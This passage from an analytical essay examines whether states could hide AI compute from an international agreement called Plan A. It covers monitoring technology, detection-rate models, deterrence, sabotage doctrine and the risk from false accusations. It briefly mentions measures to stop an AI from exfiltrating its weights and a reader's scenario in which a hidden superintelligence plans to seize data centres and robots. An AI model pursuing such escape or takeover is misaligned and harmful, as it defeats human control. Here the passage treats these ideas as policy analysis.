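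Privacy-preserving monitoring is more developed. With confidential computing, a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data from both sides and releases only the result. Nvidia's H100 already supports this, and Huawei and Google have built or announced their own versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted the technology with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

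The security of these features is doubtful, however, partly because a state has physical access to its own chips. Baker and colleagues also cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could avoid some of these problems, but Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale because they need so much computing.

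Harack and colleagues think that states could design, build and deploy some separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused effort, while new security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. Neither would reveal activity in an undeclared building, but they could still make a covert project harder to hide by allowing a state to open sites that it now keeps closed for security reasons.

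Military sites are the hardest case, because an army may not want a rival to know where its chips are. Harack and colleagues speculate that inspectors could check a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. The army would then move the container to a secret location, and the container's sensors would keep reporting that the seal is intact and that the chips are being used within the rules. The signals would have to be sent without revealing the location, and repairs might require another inspection. If this worked, the parties could account for military chips that could otherwise easily be used for a covert project.

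AI could also help intelligence agencies by comparing satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages much faster than people can. There is little public evidence that it can find hidden data centres. American spy agencies requested $9 billion for AI chips, which shows that they expect the technology to be useful, but not how well it would find a covert project. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine a developer's secrets and then have their memories wiped, but say it is unclear when such auditors would be reliable enough. These auditors would also work mostly at declared sites.

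The same technology makes false clues easier to produce. An agency might receive 1,000 tips a year, of which ten are true. If its screening keeps 80 per cent of the true tips and 2 per cent of the false ones, about 28 remain, of which eight are true. If AI-written letters and forged documents increase the number of false tips tenfold, about 206 remain, and the share that are true falls from 29 to 4 per cent. To restore the earlier share, the agency would have to keep only 0.2 per cent of the false tips while still keeping 80 per cent of the true ones.

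Some evidence would suffer much less from this flood. An AI that can write a convincing purchase order still cannot make a building give off less heat or produce a missing chip for inspectors. Agencies would therefore have reason to rely more on their own measurements and less on documents from unknown sources. AI might well help the searchers overall, but nobody has published evidence to justify assuming a much higher detection rate.

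### What states could monitor now

Governments can improve their chances without waiting for an agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend that states build their own expertise on the AI industry and expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment that makes them. States can begin this tracking alone and later share the information with trusted partners. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment.

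Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes for monitoring devices, and then want outside experts or intelligence agencies to try to defeat the devices before anyone mass-produces them. Funding has been small, and one prominent family of such devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the scenario's team expects that further work could significantly improve its model of covert projects and identify more ways to prevent or detect them.

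Early monitoring would also show how often suspicious clues appear when nobody is breaking an agreement. Governments could record how many chips companies normally lose, or how many ordinary factories install large cooling systems. Without such figures, analysts have to guess the denominator of every likelihood ratio. If a clue appears in 50 per cent of cases where a project exists and 25 per cent of innocent cases, its likelihood ratio is 2. Analysts who assume that it appears in only 10 per cent of innocent cases will use a ratio of 5. If they start by thinking a project is 10 per cent likely, three such independent clues will raise their estimate to 93 per cent, when it should be 47 per cent.

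## How long a hidden project needs before it matters

If a covert project needed fifteen years to build something dangerous, a slow search could still find it in time. But a search as slow as the one that confirmed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, about six years after construction began, would be too late if the project needed only four. In his introduction to Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers a state that has hidden 1.5 per cent of its compute. The Plan A team calculates that the state would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and give the state a decisive advantage.

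How long a hidden project needs before it matters depends on how many chips it has, how quickly they fail, which algorithms and models it starts with, and what it can later discover, copy or steal.

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. A framework published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, expresses this as "effective compute", physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In its example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. A hidden project can therefore get closer to a dangerous system every year even if it can never obtain another chip.

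### Why the authors expect more than a decade

The argument starts from the premise that compute is a main driver of AI progress, a view that is also common outside the Plan A team. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also considers algorithms and data important.

The next premise is that a hidden project would have very little compute. In the scenario's covert branch, it has 500,000 H100e, 1/200 of the compute the world uses for AI research and development. No single developer has all of the world's R&D compute, so a fairer comparison is with one leading company. In a reply to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimated that the hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, even if the state had prepared the diversion competently.

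Another reader asked the AI Futures Project why a covert project should take more than ten years to do work that racing companies would finish in about one. Having a thirtieth of the compute would turn one year into 30 only if chips were the sole limit on research. A commenter on *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* pointed out that extra compute cannot speed up a step that takes a week to show a result. For the same reason, a lack of compute does not slow that step down. If chips limited a third of the leading company's year, the hidden project would need about 11 years for the same work, and if they limited a tenth, it would need about four. The claim of more than a decade therefore holds only if compute is the bottleneck for a large part of AI research.

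The authors also assume that few new algorithms will reach the hidden project. Under Plan A, declared developers advance mainly through larger training runs, because algorithms spread and chips do not.

Plan A nevertheless requires developers to publish their research, and it acknowledges that covert projects will see virtually all the resulting algorithmic insights. The protection therefore comes from having fewer insights to publish. Plan A expects companies to spend less on discoveries that competitors will get for free, and it would use regulation to slow the research further. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, one Plan A author agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Plan A still expects some algorithmic progress to continue, partly because safety research will probably improve algorithms as a side effect.

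The last part of the argument is that the hidden project cannot use the declared AI systems, which match top human experts by the mid-2030s. The authors expect monitors to notice anyone using these systems for forbidden AI research. Copying the systems should also be difficult. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices. He presents these measures as ways to keep an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder thieves. In China, much would depend on the foreign auditors, because the state most likely to copy the models would physically control the data centres.

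None of this protects models that existed before the deal. The team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, predicted that poor security would let thieves steal AI models and that valuable algorithmic secrets would leak. A state planning to cheat could store those models with its hidden chips.

A reader who worked through the covert branch concluded that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. The authors do not treat such dates as certain, and in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top experts before 2040 without being detected.

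### A simple model of the wait

Suppose a dangerous system needs *R* times the compute that the hidden project holds, and that algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the project's chips are worth *g*^*t* times as much as at the start. The project is ready when *g*^*t* equals *R*, so

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the wait in years for three values of *R*. The last column gives the fastest algorithmic progress at which the project would still need ten years.

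| Compute needed ÷ compute held (*R*) | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | Highest *g* for a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a leading company before the deal) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 67 (the world's AI research compute against 1.5 million H100e) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 200 (the world's AI research compute against 500,000 H100e) | 13 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |

The wait depends much more on *g* than on *R*. Tripling the diversion from 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e shortens it by about a fifth, while raising *g* from 1.5 to 3 shortens it by almost two-thirds.

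The authors seem to have a low *g* in mind for a hidden project. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of them imagined a project with 100,000 chips in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040 the project had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as in 2030. That is 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, and at those rates reaching *R* = 200 would take 11 to 23 years. The example was informal and concerned a different plan, but it fits the claim of more than a decade.

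Measured progress has been much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a somewhat higher rate. That month, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* that the compute needed to match a capability others have already reached may be falling far faster. At *g* = 60, the wait for *R* = 200 would be 16 months.

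A hidden project might not be able to keep up such rates. The industry achieved them with thousands of researchers and a rapidly growing stock of chips for experiments, while the hidden project's stock would be fixed. Developers who are catching up also know which approaches worked and can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. A project trying to build something nobody had built would lack that help. Under Plan A, however, the hidden project would be behind the declared systems for years, so it would be catching up for much of that time.

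The claim of more than a decade therefore depends on algorithms improving much more slowly for the hidden project than they recently have for the industry. One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Halving the pace would turn a yearly factor of 3 into 1.7, and a factor of 6 into 2.4. With *R* = 200, the wait would be about ten years in the first case, which is close to the claim, but only about six in the second.

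### Patience, broken chips and other complications

The formula assumes that the hidden project would train its model as quickly as an ordinary developer, but it could instead train for years. If an ordinary run takes three months and *g* is 1.5, the quickest strategy for *R* = 200 is to wait about seven and a half years and then train for two and a half. This takes about ten years in total instead of 13. At *g* = 3, a longer run saves only about six months, because new algorithms would soon make it obsolete.

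Broken chips have the opposite effect. A reader of the plan suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and could not remember whether the covert project supplement dealt with this. He gave no source for the figure. If a share *a* of the working chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, the wait would become

*t* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln(1 − *a*))

If half the chips failed within five years, *a* would be about 13 per cent. For *R* = 200, the wait would rise from 13 to 20 years at *g* = 1.5, but only from 4.8 to 5.5 years at *g* = 3. Chip failures therefore delay the project most when algorithms are improving slowly. The project could limit its losses by collecting spare parts or running its chips more gently, and a state with its own chip factories might replace some of the failed chips. Better accounting of new chips would make replacement harder.

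Nobody knows *R* with any confidence, because nobody has built the dangerous system. Forecasters have long tried to infer the compute needed for human-level AI from the workings of the brain, but their estimates have been unstable. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that such AI would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, which also allowed for better algorithms, had a median of 2050. The formula uses the logarithm of *R*, which limits the effect of such errors. If the true *R* were ten times smaller than expected, the project would be ready about two years sooner at *g* = 3, or nearly six years sooner at *g* = 1.5.

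A stolen model would reduce *R* less than one might think. If it had already received half the training the dangerous system needed, the project would save about eight months at *g* = 3 and 20 months at *g* = 1.5. The project would save more time if the stolen model could do research and so increase *g*.

Even after finishing a model, a hidden project with few chips could run only a limited number of copies, while the other parties would have huge declared data centres. One reader replied that those data centres might make Plan A more dangerous, because a hidden superintelligence could plan how to seize some of them, along with the robots that the economy would by then depend on. In a world with little advanced hardware, it would first have to build factories that others could see. Judging the project only by its own chips could therefore make it look harmless for too long.

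### Whether a hidden team could rediscover restricted algorithms

A covert project would already be breaking the agreement, so it could also ignore the limits on algorithmic research that declared developers would have to obey. A reader asked what would stop it from recreating the methods everyone else had given up. The main answer was that finding algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test ideas at scale. The hidden team would have far fewer chips for such tests.

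This is a good reason to expect the team to be slow, but it applies less to methods already discovered. A team that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments behind it, and its members may remember the details from their previous jobs. Algorithms discovered shortly before the deal would be particularly easy to recover. Restrictions would give the most protection against methods that nobody had discovered yet.

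A cheating state might also run some of its experiments on declared chips, which would give the hidden project more compute than its hidden chips alone could provide. Another reader noted that, according to the plan's own transparency supplement, a cheating party could hide research inside monitored channels.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would try to halt dangerous advances altogether, so declared developers should produce even fewer new algorithms that could leak. But their systems would also stop improving, so a hidden team would need to make less progress to overtake them. Plan A keeps the declared systems ahead by giving them more chips. Tom Davidson calls the drawback of this "dry tinder". *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* estimates that if the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be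 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 than without the extra chips. The commenter who pointed to week-long experiments was objecting to these figures.

### Whether someone could find a far more efficient method

A sudden discovery could make the model irrelevant, because *g* describes gradual improvement. Open Philanthropy's framework has the same limitation, since it covers improvements to current methods but not new paradigms.

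The human brain is some evidence that a much better method exists. One reader estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million H100 equivalents could match the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains, if someone knew how to program them. The reader worried that a secret project could raise one simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months, and then train many copies in different skills.

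One author replied that sudden improvements of this kind, which work with far less compute than leading systems use, have been rare. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. He said he would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort to make such a discovery, and he acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make it easier.

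The historical argument is reasonable, but Plan A greatly increases that effort. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of AI systems, at the level of top human experts, working on science and AI safety. Monitors could forbid them to look for better learning algorithms, but research on the brain or on how AI systems work could still lead to one. If the chance of such a discovery were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent over a decade. At 3 per cent a year, it would be 26 per cent.

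If a declared laboratory made the discovery, the plan's openness would pass it to everyone, including any covert project. Keeping the discovery secret would not solve the problem either. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the method, each could still secretly run a superintelligence on hardware the other had not found. Chip limits and searches for hidden data centres could then do little, and the agreement would depend on both governments being too afraid of the technology to use it.

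### Why the starting date matters

The authors accept that a late deal would be much more dangerous, and they measure lateness against a milestone they call the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Plan A begins about a year before this milestone. One author thinks the prospects for containing covert projects look very good with that timing and would be even better with an earlier start.

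After the milestone, the hidden project could start with a copy of an AI that does much of the research. If that AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, the project's algorithms would improve about 3.4-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. With *R* = 200, the wait would fall from 13 years to a little over four. The gain would be smaller in practice because the AI would use some of the hidden chips.

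The hidden project would also have less work left to do. A supplement to AI 2027 gives about a year as a plausible time for the leading developer to get from superhuman coding to superintelligence. If a deal stopped the race halfway through that year, the hidden project would have about six months of a leading company's work left. At the slowdown calculated earlier for the case where chips limit a third of the work, it would need a little over five years to finish.

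The authors recommend starting as early as possible, and they favour pitching the plan to the current US administration as well as the next one. That is sensible advice, but in giving it they accept the objection. The timing may already be a problem. In the scenario, the governments adopt Plan A in 2029 and have the necessary infrastructure ready in 2030. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project how the team's forecasts had changed, one author said his median was now 2028 or 2029, but he didn't name the milestone. If he meant the Automated Coder, his forecast implies at least an even chance that a deal on the scenario's schedule would miss the one-year margin, in which case the hidden project could begin with its own AI researchers.

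## How the chance of detection changes the overall risk

A hidden project that starts with its own AI researchers might leave the other parties only a few years to find it. Whether it ends in disaster also depends on whether anyone attempts it, and on what the others do if they find it. An analyst can split the risk into five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

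risk = *a* × *b* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *f*] × *h*

The expression in square brackets covers the two ways a project can become relevant. Either nobody detects it in time, or somebody does but fails to stop it. The values below illustrate how the steps combine and are not estimates.

| Step | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| A party attempts a covert project within ten years | *a* | 20% |
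| It diverts enough to build something dangerous | *b* | 50% |
| Nobody detects it in time | *u* | 14% |
| The others detect it in time but fail to stop it | *f* | 30% |
| The finished project causes serious harm | *h* | 50% |

Together these values give a risk of about 2 per cent. If nobody looked for covert projects, it would be 5 per cent. Better searching that cut *u* from 14 to 2 per cent would lower the risk only to 1.6 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from projects that the others find but fail to stop. Halving *f* would lower it to 1.3 per cent. If the others could never stop a project they had found, the risk would stay at 5 per cent however well they searched, unless the searching discouraged attempts.

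Allison and Herzog's model of secret nuclear programmes covers only the first part of this calculation, because it counts undetected attempts but leaves out whether they succeed or do harm. When Allison and Herzog varied the six main inputs one at a time, the scenario with the fastest AI progress always remained the most dangerous, so the model's ranking of scenarios is more dependable than its numerical estimates.

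### The chance of staying hidden

If the detection rate is a constant *r* per year, the chance that a project stays hidden for *T* years is exp(−*rT*). At *r* = 0.2, which means an 18 per cent chance of detection in any year, a project has a 55 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years and a 14 per cent chance for ten. The rates in the table are illustrative except for the last two, which are the rough historical rates for secret weapons programmes.

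| Detection rate per year | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 14% |
| 0.21 | 53% | 12% |
| 0.4 or 0.02, equally likely | 62% | 42% |
| one discovery in 8 years | 69% | 29% |
| one discovery in 15 years | 82% | 51% |

*T* is the time until the project becomes relevant, minus the time the others need to respond. A list of research still to do on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives one author's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute would need about 14 years to do what the company does in one, or between 6 and 22 years using the ends of the interval. If the others need a year to respond and *r* is 0.2, the chance of staying hidden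 long enough would be 7 per cent in the 14-year case, 37 per cent in the 6-year case and 1.5 per cent in the 22-year case.

Uncertainty about *r* makes a large difference to a project's estimated chance of survival. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.02, its average is 0.21, and a project with exactly that rate would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The correct estimate is 42 per cent, the average of the chances of survival at the two rates, which are 2 per cent and 82 per cent. The lower rate accounts for nearly all of this estimate. A very low rate can leave the chance of survival near 100 per cent, while raising the higher rate further could only reduce its 2 per cent towards zero.

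Doubling the higher rate to 0.8 would reduce the ten-year figure only from 42 to 41 per cent, while raising the lower rate from 0.02 to 0.1 would reduce it to 19 per cent. A government therefore gains most by spending money to find out why its search might be failing. For instance, it could build a test site in its own country and see whether its analysts find it.

The rate is also unlikely to be constant, since a project is probably easiest to notice during diversion and construction. Suppose *r* is 0.5 for the first two years and 0.1 afterwards. The project then has a 17 per cent chance of lasting ten years, about the same as at a constant 0.2. But if it gets through the first two years, its chance of lasting the other eight is 45 per cent.

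The five steps also affect each other. A larger diversion makes the project more capable but easier to find, and a state is more likely to try if it expects the search to be poor. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it would make an attempt in 5 per cent of cases when *r* is 0.4 and in 40 per cent when *r* is 0.02. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance of staying hidden gives a 9 per cent chance of an attempt that stays hidden. Calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives 16 per cent, because most attempts happen where the search is weak.

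### When the prospect of detection deters

Suppose a party gains *G* if its project goes unseen and loses *L* if someone catches it, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average gain of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, 91 per cent if the gain is ten times the loss, and 9 per cent if the loss is ten times the gain.

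Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this idea into a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. In his example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly resumes and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both end up racing. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught and a race follows, so cheating raises its expected score only if the chance of detection is below 32 per cent. The scores are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.

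At the threshold of a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. In Gan's model, monitors detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month, and the other side can still respond for *w* months, so the chance of detection in that window is 1 − exp(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, a 32 per cent chance requires a rate of one detection every 31 months on average. Catching nine cheaters in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which, under Gan's assumptions, would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Neither country would pay for more than a 49 per cent chance of detection.

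Those costs may be too high. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, say the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But that hardware monitors declared sites, and their figures exclude the cost of the satellites, spies and inspectors needed to look for hidden ones.

Gan also models a faster kind of cheating, in which a country secretly resumes its whole national programme. In this case, the time available to detect the cheating shrinks as the stock of chips grows. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if a year later, and 5.7 months if after two years. Detection that took ten months would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after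 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years.

A project with only its hidden chips would be much slower, and its stock of chips would not grow. If the others had ten years to find it, a detection rate of 0.04 a year would reach Gan's threshold. Both historical rates for secret weapons programmes are higher. So with Gan's payoffs, even a mediocre search would deter a small, slow project, although it would do little to stop one that went ahead.

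The payoffs are uncertain. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may think *G* is many times larger than *L*. One participant in the forum debate about Plan A argued the opposite, that governments willing to sign such a deal would be so afraid of AI that neither would want a covert project. Another replied that each country can always gain power from an AI somewhat more capable than is best for the world, so more frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The reply is sound as game theory, but it leaves out the possibility that a government expects to lose control of its own system, in which case *G* could be negative.

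### Why beliefs matter more than the true rate

In the inequality, *p* is the would-be cheater's own estimate of the chance of detection. If Gan's threshold of 32 per cent applied, a state that believed the chance was 20 per cent would still try, even if the true figure were 60. Overestimating the chance could deter a state that would probably have escaped detection, such as one that believed the figure was 50 per cent when it was really 10. A secret improvement in satellites therefore helps to catch cheaters but does not deter them, because they don't know about it.

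States may well underestimate the chance of detection, as American security officers did during the Manhattan Project. A government that publicizes how it finds hidden sites teaches the other side how to avoid detection, so it might do better to show results without methods, for example by privately confronting the other side with a small breach it has found.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join and chip owners willing to rent or sell to it. A few well-publicised stings could make anyone who received a real offer suspect a trap. The paper also suggests that world leaders publicly declare participation in covert projects a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. Both measures would work best against private groups. A government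 running its own covert project would not run stings against it, and foreign agents who tried would be taking a serious risk.

Uncertainty about the detection rate also weakens deterrence. If the rate is known to be 0.21 per year, a ten-year project faces an 88 per cent chance of detection. If it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.02, the chance is 58 per cent. A party that stood to gain three times what it could lose would be deterred only if the chance of detection exceeded 75 per cent, so it would hold back in the first case and go ahead in the second.

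### Sanctions and withdrawal

Deterrence also requires that detection lead to a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* distinguishes punishment, which leaves a government worse off even if its action succeeds, from denial, which makes the action likely to fail. Economic sanctions, a form of punishment, could persuade a government to give up a project that was still years from success, but a government that thought it was months away might accept the sanctions and speed up the project.

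The other parties could instead withdraw from the agreement and resume their own development. This is the response in Gan's model, and a country chooses it only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added expense and danger of a race. In his example, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the added expense and danger total 0.8, so the threat to withdraw is credible. This assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In a separate simulation in the same paper, based on judgements from the AI Futures Project, the chance is 80 per cent. At that level, the recovered position in the example would be worth 0.4 and the expense and danger would total at least 0.6, so withdrawing would no longer be rational.

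A government convinced that a race would be catastrophic therefore cannot easily threaten to start one, and the other side may guess this. The parties need a response that stops the hidden project without abandoning the limits on everyone else.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could be such a response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states will not let a rival gain an AI monopoly if they can prevent it. A state would first sabotage the rival's project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks on it, then strike its data centres, and in the extreme case threaten other targets. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain a monopoly. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.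 They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

MAIM can work without a treaty, but only if each side knows what the other is building. Hendrycks has suggested that the line a state must not cross could be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be noticeable. According to MIRI's essay, foreign spies probably could not recognise this moment, because models improve gradually and in many skills at once, and developers can add abilities after training that even they did not predict. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of attack to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state would have to detect a violation before it could carry out the threat. An agreement that already grants inspections avoids this problem at declared sites, but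 not at undeclared ones.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the risks of both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and set off sabotage and retaliation. Or they might miss a new algorithm altogether. US officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them in January 2025, even though DeepSeek was not hiding. Each side might also strike early because it feared that the other was about to strike.

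*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a formula why the nuclear comparison is weak. A first nuclear strike is attractive only if the value of winning exceeds

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *I* is its cost and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails. With illustrative values of 1 for *I*, 100 for *D* and 10 per cent for *π*, winning would have to be worth 910. Doubling *D* raises this to 1,810, so the more terrible the retaliation, the safer the standoff. In a race to human-level AI, the paper argues, the loser has no way to retaliate, and a country that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely because its rival carries on. Fear of disaster then restrains nobody. MAIM tries to supply the missing threat by letting rivals attack before the project is finished, which again depends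 on their finding it.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises the essay's author has joined, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited.

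A covert project cannot easily replace lost chips, which makes it more vulnerable in one respect. Yet three attacks that each destroyed 11 per cent of its remaining chips would still leave it with 70 per cent of the original number. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, that loss would delay the project by about ten months. To end it, other parties would have to remove or destroy nearly all its chips, and they would first need to know where all of them were.

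That leaves military force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles and be dangerously unstable. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and either government would probably hesitate to bomb the other's territory on uncertain evidence. This hesitation increases *f* in the risk calculation.

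Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, so the useful question is how to make it less dangerous. This is a fair answer to people who object to sabotage, but it does not help a government find a hidden site. MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

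### Plan A's own threat

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, includes a related threat called mutually assured compute destruction. Either government could disable the other's declared computing, but would lose its own. A critic objects that the plan barely describes how the two governments would settle a dispute without doing this. In the scenario, the presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members have a procedure for settling disputes.

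The same critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI development might be the testimony of experts who disagree. Each government might then expect the other to use the switch for other reasons. For example, a country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by destroying everyone's chips. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and that he would welcome a better design. He added that open research plus this threat would still be better than no arrangement.

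The threat has another weakness against a covert project, because chips that nobody has found would survive. If China had hidden 1.5 million H100 equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median estimate, and the two governments then destroyed all the declared chips, the hidden ones would be almost the only ones left. The prospect of losing the declared economy might deter a state from cheating, but carrying out the threat would give the cheater the advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent.

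### False accusations

Gan's model assumes that every finding of cheating is true. False findings weaken deterrence because a state that may suffer for cheating anyway has less reason to be honest. If a compliant state has a chance *q* of a false accusation that costs it the full *L*, the threshold rises to

*p* > (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*)

With Gan's payoffs and an illustrative *q* of 20 per cent, the chance of detection would have to be above 45 per cent instead of 32 per cent.

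A false accusation can also end the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that one occurs in 2 per cent of years and that half of these accusations end the agreement. The agreement would then have about a 10 per cent chance of ending this way within ten years. If half of such collapses led to serious harm, false accusations would add about 5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 2 per cent from covert projects in the first example.

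A more aggressive search could therefore increase the overall risk. If the parties doubled the detection rate to 0.4 by acting on weaker evidence, the covert risk would fall from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. If this also doubled the number of false accusations, the risk from them would rise from 5 to 9 per cent. The parties can avoid much of this increase if they use weak evidence only to choose where to inspect.

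### What people have estimated

The published judgements cover different steps and rest on different assumptions about the world. The forum participant who thought that frightened governments would not cheat also put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. He was imagining a world that had dismantled its chip industry, and he expected the discovered project to "very likely get bombed". He did not say over what period. A 70 per cent chance over ten years would mean a detection rate of 0.12 a year, or about one discovery every eight years. Over five years, the rate would be 0.24 a year.

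One Plan A author gave a 10 per cent chance that an undetected project would match top human experts before 2040. This is lower than the forum participant's implied 30 per cent chance of escaping detection, but it also requires the project to succeed. Rodriguez and Cox report a different reason for confidence: about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That would reduce *h* more than *u*, since a project that stays behind may do little damage even if it is hidden.

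None of these numbers is an estimate of the overall risk from covert projects, and multiplying them would not produce one. The AI Futures Project does estimate the danger of unrestricted development. According to Gan, its worked example has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leading developers go at full speed, and about 40 per cent if a government caps the risk each company may take. Gan describes these figures as judgements, and he also ran his model with 25 per cent in place of 75. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 per cent if AI companies carry on much as they have.

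### Open withdrawal and no deal

Astral Codex Ten ranks hidden computing as the second-biggest danger of moving slowly under Plan A, behind the collapse of the deal. It gives two precedents for collapse. At one collapse in 30 years, roughly the record of the START treaties, the chance of collapse within a decade would be 28 per cent, and at one in three years, as with the Iran deal, it would be 96 per cent. In its list of further work, the AI Futures Project calls for a more serious study of such base rates that allows for how much bigger this deal would be.

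The next table compares the routes to serious harm over ten years. All its inputs are illustrative. They include a 3 per cent chance each year of open withdrawal for reasons unrelated to cheating, and a 50 per cent chance of serious harm if there is no deal or the deal ends.

| Route to serious harm | Illustrative risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| A covert project succeeds | 2% |
| Someone finds a covert project and the deal collapses (half of such cases) | 4% |
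| A false accusation ends the deal | 5% |
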